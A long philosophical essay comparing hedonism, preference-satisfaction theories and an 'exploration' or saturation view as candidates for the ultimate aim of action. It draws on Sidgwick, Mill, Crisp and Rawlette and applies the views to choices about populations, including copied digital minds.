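# The Ultimate Aim of Action: Welfare, Preferences or the Exploration of Conscious States

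## What an ultimate aim is

An ultimate aim is something worth bringing about for its own sake, and it gives other aims their point. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what it should be. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates disputes the claim that pleasure is the highest good. Philosophers from Epicurus to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill have defended the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Three answers lead to very different choices once people can decide which lives will exist.

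Hedonists answer that experiences should feel good and not bad. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who rejected hedonism, described it in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903) as the view that everything other than pleasure, including virtue, knowledge, life and beauty, is good only as a means to pleasure.

The preference answer is that people, and any other beings that want things, should get what they want. A preference counts as satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, even if she never finds out. Some who give this answer count only idealised preferences, meaning what someone would want if she were informed and reasoned well.

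The exploration view is that a civilisation should realise as much as it can of the range of valuable conscious experience. A conscious state, or experience, is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as tasting salt or grieving for a friend. The philosopher William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, proposed an exact version of the view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). In this draft theory, a good experience adds less value to the world the more near-duplicates it has.

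### Means and ends

A father takes extra shifts at a warehouse to earn money for his daughter's piano lessons. He says the lessons are good because they teach her to play, and playing is good because she loves it. If someone asks him what is good about that, he will probably run out of reasons and say that it just is good for her to enjoy herself. The shifts, the money and the lessons have instrumental value, which means they are good for what they lead to. If the father is right, her enjoyment has intrinsic value because it is good for its own sake.

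The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a similar chain, starting from the goodness of helping people in need, to support the claim that such chains must end. If one thing is good because of another, and that is good because of a third, something in the chain must be good in itself.

The argument does not determine where the chain ends. The father might have stopped at the fact that his daughter wants to play, which would be the preference answer. Or he might have said that music gives her a kind of experience she would otherwise never have had, which is closer to the exploration view. The chain may also end in more than one place. The American philosopher William Frankena listed many intrinsic goods, including life, knowledge, friendship, freedom, adventure and novelty. A list of this kind, applied to how well a person's life goes, is called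 an objective list theory. Most philosophers who have written on the matter have agreed with Plato and Aristotle that something besides pleasure is intrinsically good.

Moore proposed testing a candidate for the ultimate aim by imagining it existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. He thought this test counted against hedonism. A hedonist has to rank a world of pleasure alone, with no knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty or moral character, above a world that has all of these but slightly less pleasure, which Moore found absurd.

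However, the test can miss things that are valuable for their own sake. Christine Korsgaard distinguished being good for its own sake from being good because of one's internal properties. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Someone may value the pen for its own sake, but its value comes from its history, which can't be discovered by examining the pen alone. The exploration view needs to allow for value of this kind, because whether an experience is the first of its sort or the millionth depends on its relation to other experiences, and every experience considered in isolation is the first.

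Some philosophers doubt that anything is good for its own sake. The pragmatist John Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another, so drawing up a timeless list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is derivative, since even if something had intrinsic value, we could not know it. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some things may have intrinsic value even if we don't know it, seems right. Dewey's objection is harder to answer, but it is a stronger reason to doubt any finished list than to stop asking what an action, such as the father's extra shifts, is ultimately for.

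### Welfare, the value of a world, and what to do

People often confuse three questions: what makes a life go well for whoever lives it, what makes the world better, and what an agent should do. Suppose John is a villain in excellent health. His health is good for him, but one may well deny that it makes the world better. Someone who denies this may still think that poisoning him would be wrong.

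A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life, or a moment of it, goes for them. Hedonism in the strict sense is only a theory of welfare, on which a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. It yields an ultimate aim when combined with welfarism, the view that only facts about welfare make one outcome better than another. Welfarism leaves open how to add up the welfare of different individuals, or whether to add it up at all. The simplest option is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another when its sum of welfare is greater.

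The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, worked out what this implies for population. By the greatest happiness he meant the largest surplus of pleasure over pain, counting every being that can feel either, including animals and future generations. Calculating this surplus requires measuring all pleasures and pains on one scale, and he granted that objections to this assumption are objections to the whole method. He then concluded, as many earlier utilitarians had not, that the best population size is the one at which the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, which may not be the size at which the average is highest. If ten million people have an average welfare of 8, the total is 80 million. If twenty million have an average of 5, the total is 100 million, so the larger population is better on the total view. The smaller is better on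 the average view, which the *Glossary* of an online textbook on utilitarianism defines as ranking outcomes by average well-being. The total also doesn't determine how to divide a given amount of happiness among a given number of people, so Sidgwick had to add a principle of equality for such cases.

The exploration view is mainly an answer to the question about the world. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill rejects formal welfarism, the view that outcomes can be ranked by their welfare levels alone. He keeps the looser idea that the value of a world depends only on facts about those who have welfare, including which experiences they have. A critical essay, *The Reified Referent*, objects that a change cannot make a world better if no individual gains from it. The two sides could agree completely about how well each life goes and still disagree about this.

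Concluding that an action is right because it makes the world better requires a further premise. Sidgwick distinguished the Right (rules of conduct) from the Good (ends), and remarked that people commonly think moral rules absolutely binding without supposing that the whole human good lies in obeying them. Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Moore at first made this true by definition. Later, as the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2014) recounts, he dropped the definition and declared it self-evident that knowingly making the world worse than one could have made it is always wrong. Hurka reasonably comments that this gives people who don't already accept the view little argument for it.

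So a person can accept hedonism about welfare and decline to maximise welfare. She may think that fairness improves an outcome even when it adds nothing to total welfare, or that she may not break a promise merely to raise the total a little. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, counts among Sidgwick's errors both defining right conduct as whatever produces the most happiness and preferring total to average happiness. A classical utilitarian accepts hedonism, welfarism, the total view and consequentialism, but these are separate claims, and an objection to one may not count against the others.

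### Judging actions and deciding what to do

Even someone who accepts all of these claims need not constantly calculate. A standard of judgement specifies what makes an action right, while a method of deciding is a procedure for choosing what to do. The method that does best by a given standard may not involve thinking about that standard at all. The classic illustration is the paradox of hedonism, the observation that aiming at pleasure can reduce it.

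Sidgwick explained the paradox with the example of a game. Before it starts, an ordinary player wants the excitement of the contest and does not care about winning. But to get the full excitement, he has to want to win while he is playing, and a player who keeps thinking about his own enjoyment never quite enters into the game. Study likewise gives the most pleasure to people who are so curious that they forget themselves, and artists get the full pleasure of their work only when they are not thinking about that pleasure. Sidgwick found the effect hardly noticeable in passive pleasures of the senses. A glutton, for example, can think constantly about the pleasure of eating without losing his appetite.

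Sidgwick did not think this was an objection to making pleasure one's ultimate aim, though it looks like one. He called the pursuit of one's own pleasure "practically self-limiting", meaning that whoever wants pleasure should put it partly out of sight and aim at other things. He saw no great difficulty in that, because people often become absorbed in the means and forget their original goals, and someone who throws himself into a pursuit will usually come to care about it. He did admit that someone whose ultimate aim is his own happiness cannot have the special pleasure of complete self-renunciation, but he thought that pleasure too rare to matter much.

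In *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality* (1984), Peter Railton made the related argument that consequentialist theories need not defeat themselves by estranging people from their commitments. *The Alienation Objection* describes his "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone who has committed himself to a consequentialist life without being much concerned to think like a consequentialist. A passage from Railton, quoted in the blog post *Regulating Aims* (2007), shows how an aim can guide action in the background. A man may act for his partner's sake rather than for the happiness she brings him, yet still recognise that he would not have entered the relationship if it had seemed unlikely to make him happy.

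Moral rules can have the same role. Act utilitarians judge each action by its results, but *Types of Utilitarianism* explains that they recommend almost always following rules such as "don't lie", because people who follow them get better results. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should decide what to do mainly by following rules, but he sees a possible problem in prescribing rules for making decisions while giving them no part in what makes actions right.

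The distinction does not fully resolve the paradox. In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz uses it as an objection to hedonism as a theory of welfare, which is not a method for making decisions. He argues that the same objection applies to the theory that welfare consists in satisfying desires, but that certain sophisticated versions of both theories escape it. If he is right, the paradox gives us reason to state either theory more carefully, but not to prefer one to the other.

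### A society choosing which lives to create

Suppose a society has a fixed stock of resources that it can use only to create new lives, and it knows which life yields the most welfare per unit of resources. It could use all the resources to create identical copies of that life, or it could create many very good lives, no two of them much alike and most of them slightly worse than the best.

No society has yet faced a clear choice between welfare and variety. Forethought notes that when institutions have tried to enforce uniformity, they have tended to make people worse off as well, so concern for welfare and concern for variety both counted against it. With digital minds, which run on a computer and which someone could therefore copy exactly, the two concerns would favor different outcomes. The result could be a monoculture, a future made up almost entirely of copies of one life or experience.

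A hedonist who accepts the total view compares only total pleasure, so they would choose the copies if the copies contain more of it. On the preference view, much depends on whose preferences count. The people making the choice may want a varied future. The people they would create have no wants yet, and it is not obvious that creating a new want and satisfying it improves anything. On the exploration view, a late copy adds less than an early one, so a varied population may be better even with less total pleasure. People who hold these different views can therefore disagree about which population is better even if they agree about how pleasant the lives would be.

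### What can count as evidence

Measurement cannot show whether variety is worth having for its own sake. Philosophers rely a good deal on judgements about cases, like Moore's about his two worlds. These judgements are some evidence, but people may be responding to a feature that the case excludes. Someone who recoils from a billion copies of one happy life may be imagining how bored he would be, although nobody in the example is bored.

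We can also check a proposed ultimate end for consistency. Anyone who holds that happiness on the whole is the ultimate end, and that additional happy people add to it, has to accept that a larger and less happy population can be the better one. Sidgwick saw that common sense would find his formula a little absurd, but he kept it, attributing the apparent absurdity to the formula's show of exactness in a matter where all calculation is rough. Another philosopher may reject the conclusion and therefore a premise. We cannot consistently accept the premises and deny the conclusion, but we have to decide which to give up.

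Sidgwick was explaining a judgement away, which is an old way of arguing. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that people condemn the pleasures of food, drink and sex only because of the pain and the loss of later pleasures that follow, so pleasure itself is good. The judgement in favour of a varied future can be explained away in two similar ways. Variety usually helps people to explore and learn, so we may like it only as a useful means. We are also unsure what is valuable, and a varied future is a sensible hedge. MacAskill accepts both points but reports that the uniform future still seems worse to him. How much weight his report deserves depends on how well people can set such associations aside, and introspection is not a reliable way to judge that.

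A theory can also be fitted too closely to the judgements it is supposed to explain. MacAskill says openly that, for now, he treats the mathematics of his view as a way to generate the ranking of outcomes that he and Tarsney want. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises him for this, appealing to Karl Popper. The criticism has some force, because a theory's match with the judgements it was built to fit is not independent support for it. Independent support would have to come from cases that its makers did not use in building it, or from a reason why value should behave in the way they describe. Hedonists must give reasons too. Moore observed that Sidgwick was the only hedonist to recognise that the claim that pleasure is the sole good must rest on intuition.

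## Pleasure and the absence of suffering

Hedonists about welfare hold that only pleasure is good for anyone and only pain is bad, but they use both words broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* counts relief, gratitude and tranquillity among the pleasures, and boredom, grief and dread among the pains. Hedonists don't count the absence of pain as an extra good. Roger Crisp points out in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) that a stone has no pains either.

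Crisp adds the condition that pleasant experiences are good for us because they are pleasant. He would call someone a desire theorist if she agreed that only pleasure is good for us but thought it was good because we want it.

Hedonism about welfare is a claim about what benefits people, not about what they pursue. Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us, and Bentham asserted both doctrines in the first two sentences of his main work. Decades earlier, Joseph Butler had objected to psychological hedonism on the grounds that people also want esteem and knowledge, and David Hume had added fame and vengeance. A psychological hedonist can answer that we want these things only because we expect them to please us. On this view, a soldier who dies in pain to save his comrades does it for half a second's pleasure in his own heroism. The Stanford entry observes that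 being able to tell such a story is no reason to believe it. Hedonists about welfare don't need to accept psychological hedonism. People might pursue many things and benefit only from the pleasure they get, and if they did pursue only pleasure, that could still be a mistake.

### Bentham's sum and Mill's judges

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham wanted legislators to be able to weigh pleasures and pains against one another. He listed seven things that affect the value of a pleasure: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, its fecundity (the chance that more pleasures will follow it), its purity (the chance that pains will not follow it) and its extent (the number of people it reaches). To judge an act, we add up the pleasures it produces for each person affected and subtract the pains, then add the results together.

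Bentham gave no figures, but we can supply some. Suppose forty people go to a street party with loud music. Each enjoys it at an intensity of 5 for four hours, which adds 20 units, and feels tired the next morning at −2 for three hours, which subtracts 6. One guest in ten makes a friend whose company will later bring her 50 units, so the chance of this is worth 5 units to each guest. The balance is 19 per guest, or 760 for all forty. Ten neighbours lie awake at −4 for four hours and lose 16 each, or 160 in all. The party's net gain is 600 units.

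The sum leaves out how soon the pleasures come. If distant pleasures matter less only because they are less likely to arrive, then counting nearness as well as certainty would count the same thing twice. Bentham thought that people should keep the procedure in mind, though he did not expect them to go through all of it before every decision. He thought their judgements would be more exact the more closely they followed it.

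Critics had long called hedonism a philosophy for pigs, since a pig can have plenty of pleasure. In *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, an extract from *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He proposed comparing two pleasures by asking competent judges, people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, apart from any feeling of moral obligation, it is the more valuable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it comes with more discontent, its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters. When the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill was confident that they would favour a life that uses the higher faculties, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a contented fool.

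Many people who start out loving poetry end up preferring an easy life. Mill says they have lost their capacity for the nobler pleasure, a capacity he calls a "very tender plant". No doubt this happens, but it makes his test hard to refute, because he can dismiss anyone who settles for the lower pleasure as no longer competent to judge. He is more convincing when he says that we need the same judges to compare quantities. Only people who have felt two pains can tell which is sharper, so someone who distrusts the judges about quality can't avoid relying on them by appealing to intensity instead.

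The standard objection to Mill, which Crisp sets out, is a dilemma. If the judges prefer poetry because it is more pleasant, then its higher quality is just a greater quantity of pleasure. If they prefer it because it is nobler, then nobility is a good in its own right and Mill has given up hedonism. Mill's account suggests the latter, since he thinks the preference is best described as coming from a sense of dignity. Sidgwick thought that a person who ranks a less pleasant feeling above a more pleasant one really prefers something about the conditions in which the less pleasant one arises, not the feeling itself. This left him with a purely quantitative hedonism, and he needed an argument that those conditions have no value of their own.

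### Sidgwick's argument from consciousness

Sidgwick argued by elimination that if anything about human life is ultimately desirable, it must be consciousness. Digestion and movement keep us alive, but considered purely as physical processes they are neither good nor bad. But some consciousness is painful, so not all of it can be ultimately desirable. Hardly anyone today would say that the hours a martyr spends under torture are in themselves desirable for him, however admirable he is.

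Conscious life includes thinking and willing as well as feeling, and perhaps these are good too. In an example from Sidgwick, a man prefers knowing a painful truth to living with a comfortable fiction, then discovers that the "truth" was false. He will think that he chose wrongly, although the discovery doesn't change what his state of mind was. So he wanted a relation between his mind and the facts, which is not part of his consciousness. Without that relation and the feelings that go with it, what remains of the thought seems neutral.

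This leaves the relations themselves, such as knowing the truth, being free and responding to real beauty. Sidgwick gives two arguments that they are not ultimately good. First, when he reflects calmly, he finds that he can justify their importance only by the happiness they bring. Second, people ordinarily seem to praise them roughly in proportion to that happiness. They honour science most when it has practical benefits, and both sides of the dispute over experiments on live animals argued mainly about the benefits and the suffering. Sidgwick adds that anyone who believes in several ultimate goods has to say how much knowledge is worth how much pain, and he had found no systematic answer that deserved serious consideration.

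The appeal to common sense is weak, as Sidgwick partly admitted. Knowledge and happiness usually go together, so praise that tracks one will also track the other. His reflective argument has a more serious gap. He considers truth apart from consciousness and finds nothing desirable in it, but the two together might still be worth more than the consciousness alone. Moore called such a combination an organic whole. Stuart Rachels explains in *Hedonic Value* (1998) that the value of an organic whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, understanding a proof is worth more than the pleasure of understanding it, even though a proof that nobody reads may be worthless.

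Crisp replies that if understanding can add to someone's welfare alongside enjoyment, it should be able to do so without enjoyment. He describes a woman, R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and lives virtuously and autonomously, but takes no pleasure in anything she does. It is hard to see what good her life does her. The example counts against the view that achievement benefits people by itself, but not against the view that achievement benefits people only when they enjoy it, and then benefits them more than the enjoyment alone would.

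### What makes an experience pleasant

According to a felt-quality theory, pleasant experiences have a feeling in common, and that feeling makes them pleasant. The obvious objection is that eating well, walking briskly in the country and listening to music feel quite different from one another, and most people who look for a common feeling fail to find one. The only thing Sidgwick could find in common was that people regard all these feelings as desirable.

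Kagan suggested that pleasantness might be like volume. A bell and a horn make very different sounds, yet we can rank them by loudness, and loudness is not a further sound. Crisp was not convinced, arguing that we can hear how loud a sound is and group loud sounds together, but cannot pick out a corresponding property in our pleasures. He was relying on his own introspection, and other people report differently. He may have later changed his mind, because the Stanford entry counts him among the felt-quality theorists, citing his 2006 work.

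On an attitude theory, an experience is pleasant because the person having it takes a certain attitude to it, usually wanting or liking it. Herbert Spencer defined pleasure as a feeling that we try to bring into consciousness and keep there. Sidgwick objected that exciting pleasures move us more than their pleasantness warrants, and that someone being tickled wants the tickling to stop although it hardly hurts. Justin Gosling gave the counterexample of someone who enjoys a subtle whiff of scent partly because it is fleeting, and who would feel nauseated at the thought of it continuing. Crisp answered in 2003 that she wants the experience she is having, as it is, at the time she has it. He also required that she want it because of how it feels. Otherwise an artist who finds creative work acutely stressful, but wants the experience because she believes it valuable in itself, would count as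 enjoying it.

Sharon Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023) cites Jaak Panksepp's evidence that grief and loneliness share some neural pathways with the distress of physical pain, and that opiates relieve both. It also cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated bodily and mental pleasures on a single scale and then tended to make the choices with the highest total. These results suggest that the brain compares very different experiences on a common scale. They don't settle the dispute, because that scale could measure either a felt quality or the strength of a want, and the ratings would be the same.

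The choice between the theories matters for hedonism. If wanting an experience makes it good for me, it is natural to ask why wanting a friendship doesn't make the friendship good for me too. Crisp answers that the good-making feature has two parts, being an experience and being liked. He denies that the restriction to experiences is arbitrary, because hedonists begin from the conviction that only conscious experience can affect welfare. But people who don't share that conviction have no reason to accept the restriction, so an attitude theory leads them towards the preference view.

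### Knowing pleasure's goodness by feeling it

Rawlette offers a reason to start from experience. She calls her view analytic hedonism, because she holds that pleasant experience is intrinsically good by definition. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who feels pleasure is directly aware of a quality that she can describe accurately only as good, and in pain she is aware of one that she can describe accurately only as bad.
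2. Those qualities are what "intrinsically good" and "intrinsically bad" mean.
3. Nothing that lacks those qualities is intrinsically good or bad.
4. So pleasant experiences are the only intrinsic goods, unpleasant ones are the only intrinsic evils, and we can observe these facts.

Sharon Street and Christine Korsgaard would deny that we are aware of any such quality. They hold that pain is bad because of our attitude to the sensation. Korsgaard notes that lying down helps with pain although the sensations stay the same, and that pain wouldn't hurt if we could relax and enjoy it. Rawlette agrees that the sensation alone does not make pain bad. Patients on morphine, and some who have had lobotomies, report that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. She thinks these patients have lost a feeling of badness, whereas Street would say they have lost an inclination to avoid the sensation.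 Rawlette objects that people can pull away from harm by reflex without feeling pain, and that newborns feel pain though they cannot form plans.

She also describes the doctor Paul Brand's attempts to protect leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. He gave them gloves and socks with pressure sensors that signalled danger, but they went on injuring themselves. When he replaced the signal with a painful one, in a part of the body that still had feeling, they switched it off. Brand's experience is good evidence that pain moves people in a way that information doesn't, but weaker evidence that pain is intrinsically bad, because what happened is consistent with Street's view.

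The claim about meaning faces Moore's open question argument. People who understand the words can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" don't mean the same. Allan Gibbard similarly points out that the sentence "Not all that is pleasant is good" is coherent. Rawlette replies that it is coherent only because "good" can mean good overall. On her view, a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, but his disposition to enjoy torture does so much harm that the disposition is terrible overall. She says it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way.

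Perhaps it would be, but this shows at most that pleasure is one of the intrinsic goods. To exclude the others, she must show that nothing without the quality is intrinsically good, and here the argument seems to fail. If that claim were true by definition, Frankena would have been contradicting himself, not just making a mistake, when he listed knowledge and friendship as intrinsic goods. We may well learn what goodness is from pleasure, as we learn what heat is from touch. But other things could still be good, just as the centre of the sun is hot although nobody has felt it.

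Rachels makes a weaker claim that is harder to refute. He holds that a severely painful experience gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way. We know this, he says, from experience and not from the meanings of words, just as we know how many particles an atom's nucleus contains. His argument does not require pleasantness and goodness to be the same thing, and it does not show that pleasantness is the only good.

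Both philosophers also argue that pleasure and pain give everyone reasons, not only the person who feels them. Rawlette says her own pain seems to her to call for help from anyone who could give it. This may be a belief she has acquired about pain rather than part of how it feels, since a newborn in pain presumably has no notion of what other people ought to do. Her argument from personal identity is better. If no deep fact makes tomorrow's headache mine in a way that yours isn't, it is hard to see why I should have a reason to prevent mine but not yours.

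### The argument from evolution

Sidgwick could not show that reason favours everyone's happiness over one's own. Both aims seemed rational to him, and he called this the dualism of practical reason. Michael Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, explains that this dualism kept him from concluding that utilitarianism is the only rational answer to what we ought to do. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to resolve it using an argument meant to undermine ethics. Street had argued that natural selection shaped our value judgements, which gives us reason to doubt that they track objective truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that this is a reason to doubt judgements favouring ourselves and our kin, but not the judgement that everyone's welfare matters equally.

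Singer defended preference utilitarianism for most of his career. He followed R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements express preferences we are willing to apply to everyone, which made preferences the obvious thing to count. Once Singer came to believe that some things are good whatever anyone prefers, he needed to say which things. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and de Lazari-Radek sided with Sidgwick in accepting hedonism.

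An evolutionary argument for hedonism extends the reasoning from whose welfare counts to what welfare is:

1. If natural selection would have led us to make a value judgement whether or not it was true, our making it is no evidence that it is true.
2. Selection, together with the social life that grew out of it, explains in this way why we value things other than pleasure, such as achievement and status.
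3. We have evidence that pleasure is good and pain is bad which does not depend on what selection led us to believe.
4. So we have evidence for the hedonist's value and none for its rivals.

Selection sometimes favours beliefs because they are true. Creatures that could tell where a cliff edge was, for example, were more likely to survive. Someone who believes in the value of friendship can similarly say that friends really are good for us and that our ancestors did well partly because they noticed this. Ruling this out would require showing that selection favoured the belief whether or not it was true, which is difficult. Even if the evolutionary argument succeeds, it shows only that we have no evidence that achievement is good, not that achievement is worthless.

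The explanation of our other values is mostly conjecture. Crisp supposes that we admire accomplishment because hunter-gatherers rewarded successful members of the group with food and esteem. He may be right, but he also argues that these other values vary a great deal between cultures, whereas everyone has always sought pleasure. Evolution alone can't explain the other values if they vary that much, and we would expect everyone to seek pleasure if natural selection gave us that motive.

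In Guy Kahane's objection, as the article *Evolution and Utilitarianism* presents it, the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally has little content until we say what welfare is, and evolution probably also shaped the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad. An animal that didn't mind injury would leave few descendants. To be consistent, de Lazari-Radek and Singer would then have to give up the belief about pleasure and pain along with the ones they reject.

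Hedonists can answer that we know pain is bad by feeling it, so they don't have to rely on a judgement produced by evolution. But then the evolutionary argument depends on the argument from acquaintance. The two do fit together, since acquaintance supports the goodness of pleasure without excluding other goods, and the evolutionary argument is supposed to exclude them. The case for excluding them still rests on the conjecture about where our other values came from. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, has since taken a more sceptical view of the debate, partly because of disagreement between philosophers who seem equally well placed to judge.

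### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp also invented one of the best-known cases against hedonism. An angel offers two lives to a soul waiting in heaven to be born on Earth. The soul can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at seventy-seven. Or it can be an oyster, whose only experience is a mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

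If Haydn's life contains 100 units of pleasure a year, it contains 7,700 in all. If the oyster gets a tenth of a unit a year, its total matches Haydn's after 77,000 years and then exceeds it. Different figures would change only how long the oyster takes to catch up. Sidgwick recognised that if one pleasure is more intense than another in some definite ratio, enough extra duration will make up the difference, yet most people would still choose Haydn's life.

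A hedonist can deny that there is a definite ratio. Crisp imagines a woman who has just finished *Pride and Prejudice* and compares it with an ice-cold lemonade on a hot day. The lemonade may be the more intense pleasure, but she says that no amount of it would make up for losing the novel, because she enjoyed its wit and its characters. Crisp's account keeps Mill's idea of higher pleasures without his appeal to nobility. It holds that her enjoyment is still the only thing that benefits her, and that the book's qualities explain why she enjoys it so much.

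The reply runs into difficulty with a long series of pleasures from the novel to the lemonade, each only slightly less fine than the one before. If no quantity of lemonade can match the novel, then either at some point in the series a barely noticeable loss of quality outweighs any gain in quantity, or each step down is worth taking for enough extra quantity although the whole descent is not. The first option is hard to believe. Rachels, who rejects the distinction between higher and lower pleasures, argues for something like the second option in other cases, because experience A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the idea that pleasures can be ranked on a single scale, and therefore Bentham's sum.

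Crisp then supposes that the angel offers to alter the soul's desires so that, knowing both lives, it would want the oyster's life far more, and would go on wanting it intensely while living it. On the attitude theory Crisp was defending, this would make the oyster's life extremely pleasant, and he accepts that it would then be the better one. He suggests that we resist this conclusion because we are relying on our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's, or because we think creativity is valuable whether or not anyone enjoys it. Hedonists need a similar explanation for our reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine. Rawlette also allows, without supposing any change in desires, that a very happy pig may well have an intrinsically more valuable life than a barely happy human.

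These explanations might be correct, but anyone could explain away an unwelcome judgement in this way, so they help hedonism only if there are good independent arguments for it. The arguments from acquaintance and evolution are not strong enough to make the preference for Haydn look like a mistake, but they do give a reason not to treat that preference as decisive.

### Comparing pleasures between people

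Adding up pleasures and pains, as in the street party sum with its 5s and −4s, requires a single scale that fixes the ratio between any two pleasures and a zero point between pleasure and pain. Sidgwick thought that experience gave some support to the zero point, since we often pass from one to the other and must be in between at least momentarily.

Sidgwick was much less confident about the ratios, even for one person. He wrote that over a good dinner he often could not say which of two dishes pleased him more. When he compared work with rest, or scientific discovery with doing someone a kindness, in most cases he could not decide with confidence. At least one of the two feelings is usually remembered or imagined, and we do both badly. But Cabanac's subjects evidently gave ratings that predicted their choices, so people may have a more usable scale than Sidgwick found in himself.

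Even with a scale for each person, we still can't compare one person's pleasures and pains with another's. Suppose that Ann and Ben both have headaches, there is one tablet, and relief is worth 4 on Ann's scale and 6 on Ben's. On these numbers, Ben should have it. If we double every number on Ann's scale, her preferences stay the same, and so do the ratios between her own pleasures and pains, but relief is now worth 8 on her scale, so she should have the tablet. We can't work out which set of numbers to put beside Ben's from Ann's choices or from her comparisons among her own experiences.

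Crisp proposes using as a common unit one minute of an experience that the person prefers, with a certain strength, to having no experience. This helps only if we can tell when two people's preferences are equally strong. He suggests looking at what else Ann would pass up to get what she wants, but this again compares her wants only with one another. He also suggests looking at how satisfied she feels when she gets it, but that is a felt intensity of the kind we were trying to measure.

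The best evidence is probably indirect. Ann and Ben have similar nervous systems, the same drugs relieve their pain, and they wince at similar injuries. If they also give similar reports, the simplest explanation is that their headaches hurt about equally. This inference is good enough for many decisions about large groups, where differences between individuals tend to cancel out. Bentham noticed that people who value land ignore the intensity of the pleasure it will give, because that depends on how each owner uses it. The inference gets weaker as the bodies and brains become less alike, and we have very little evidence for an oyster.

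## The satisfaction of preferences

Satisfying a preference need not involve any feeling of satisfaction, as *Desire-Fulfilment theory* (Heathwood 2015) makes explicit. For example, a mother wants her son to pass his driving test, and he passes at ten in the morning but doesn't tell her until the evening. On the preference view, she gets what she wants at ten, although she feels no satisfaction until he tells her. If he had failed but told her he had passed, she would have felt satisfied without getting what she wanted.

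As a theory of welfare, the view is that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants and badly to the extent that she doesn't, with stronger preferences counting for more. Like hedonism, it becomes an ultimate aim only when combined with welfarism and some way of adding up welfare. Its defenders usually count only what people want for its own sake. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), an earlier draft of the same survey, describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good.

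### Actual, informed and idealised preferences

People also want things for their own sake that turn out to be bad for them. In another of Heathwood's examples, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual response is to count only informed preferences, those he would have if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts except facts about what is good. If the man knew what the pie would do to him, he would probably not want it. Sidgwick formulated a theory of this kind but did not finally accept it, and John Rawls later adopted a version.

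Heathwood thinks the theory can count actual preferences and still give the right advice. Eating the pie is good for the man in itself, but it frustrates his later wishes not to feel sick and to go on a hike. Suppose his wish for the pie has a strength of 5 and the later wishes have a combined strength of 40. Eating it then scores 5 − 40 = −35, and refusing it scores −5 + 40 = 35. This reply works even if he would still want the pie with full information.

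Satisfying the preferences a person would have if fully informed may not benefit them as they are now, as James Griffin illustrated with caviar. If Griffin fully appreciated caviar, he might want it, but since he doesn't appreciate it, giving him some now would not benefit him. Peter Railton's solution was to ask the informed person for advice. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, quotes his test, in which we give a person, A, complete knowledge and unlimited powers of imagination, and ask the resulting A+ what he would want A to want. A+ may love caviar himself but not want A to have it.

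But A+ might despise A for his ignorance and wish him ill. We could stipulate that A+ wants only what is good for A, but the account would then be circular, because it would use the idea of what is good for A to explain what is good for A. Murphy (1999) reports Connie Rosati's further objection that learning enough to assess every possible way of life would change a person so much that the resulting desires would have no authority over the person she is now.

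Idealising preferences seems unnecessary when a mistake later causes trouble. It is more useful when nobody ever discovers the mistake. For example, a man may want his nephew to have his house because he wrongly believes that the nephew is kind. If the nephew gets the house, none of the man's later wishes will be frustrated, so counting only actual preferences gives us no reason to discount his wish about the house.

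### Why people's own preferences seem to matter

The economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, connects the view to the Golden Rule. He would want others to satisfy his preferences, which is not always the same as making him happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs.

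Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, takes this example from Griffin to illustrate preference-hedonism, the theory that one experience is better for a person than another if he prefers it. On this theory, Freud's life went better because he had the experience he preferred. A hedonist who measures only how pleasant Freud's states were would have to say that he chose the worse one.

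Respect for a person's judgement isn't enough reason to believe that his preferences determine what benefits him. A doctor can respect a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion without thinking that the refusal is good for him. She may think only that the decision is his to make.

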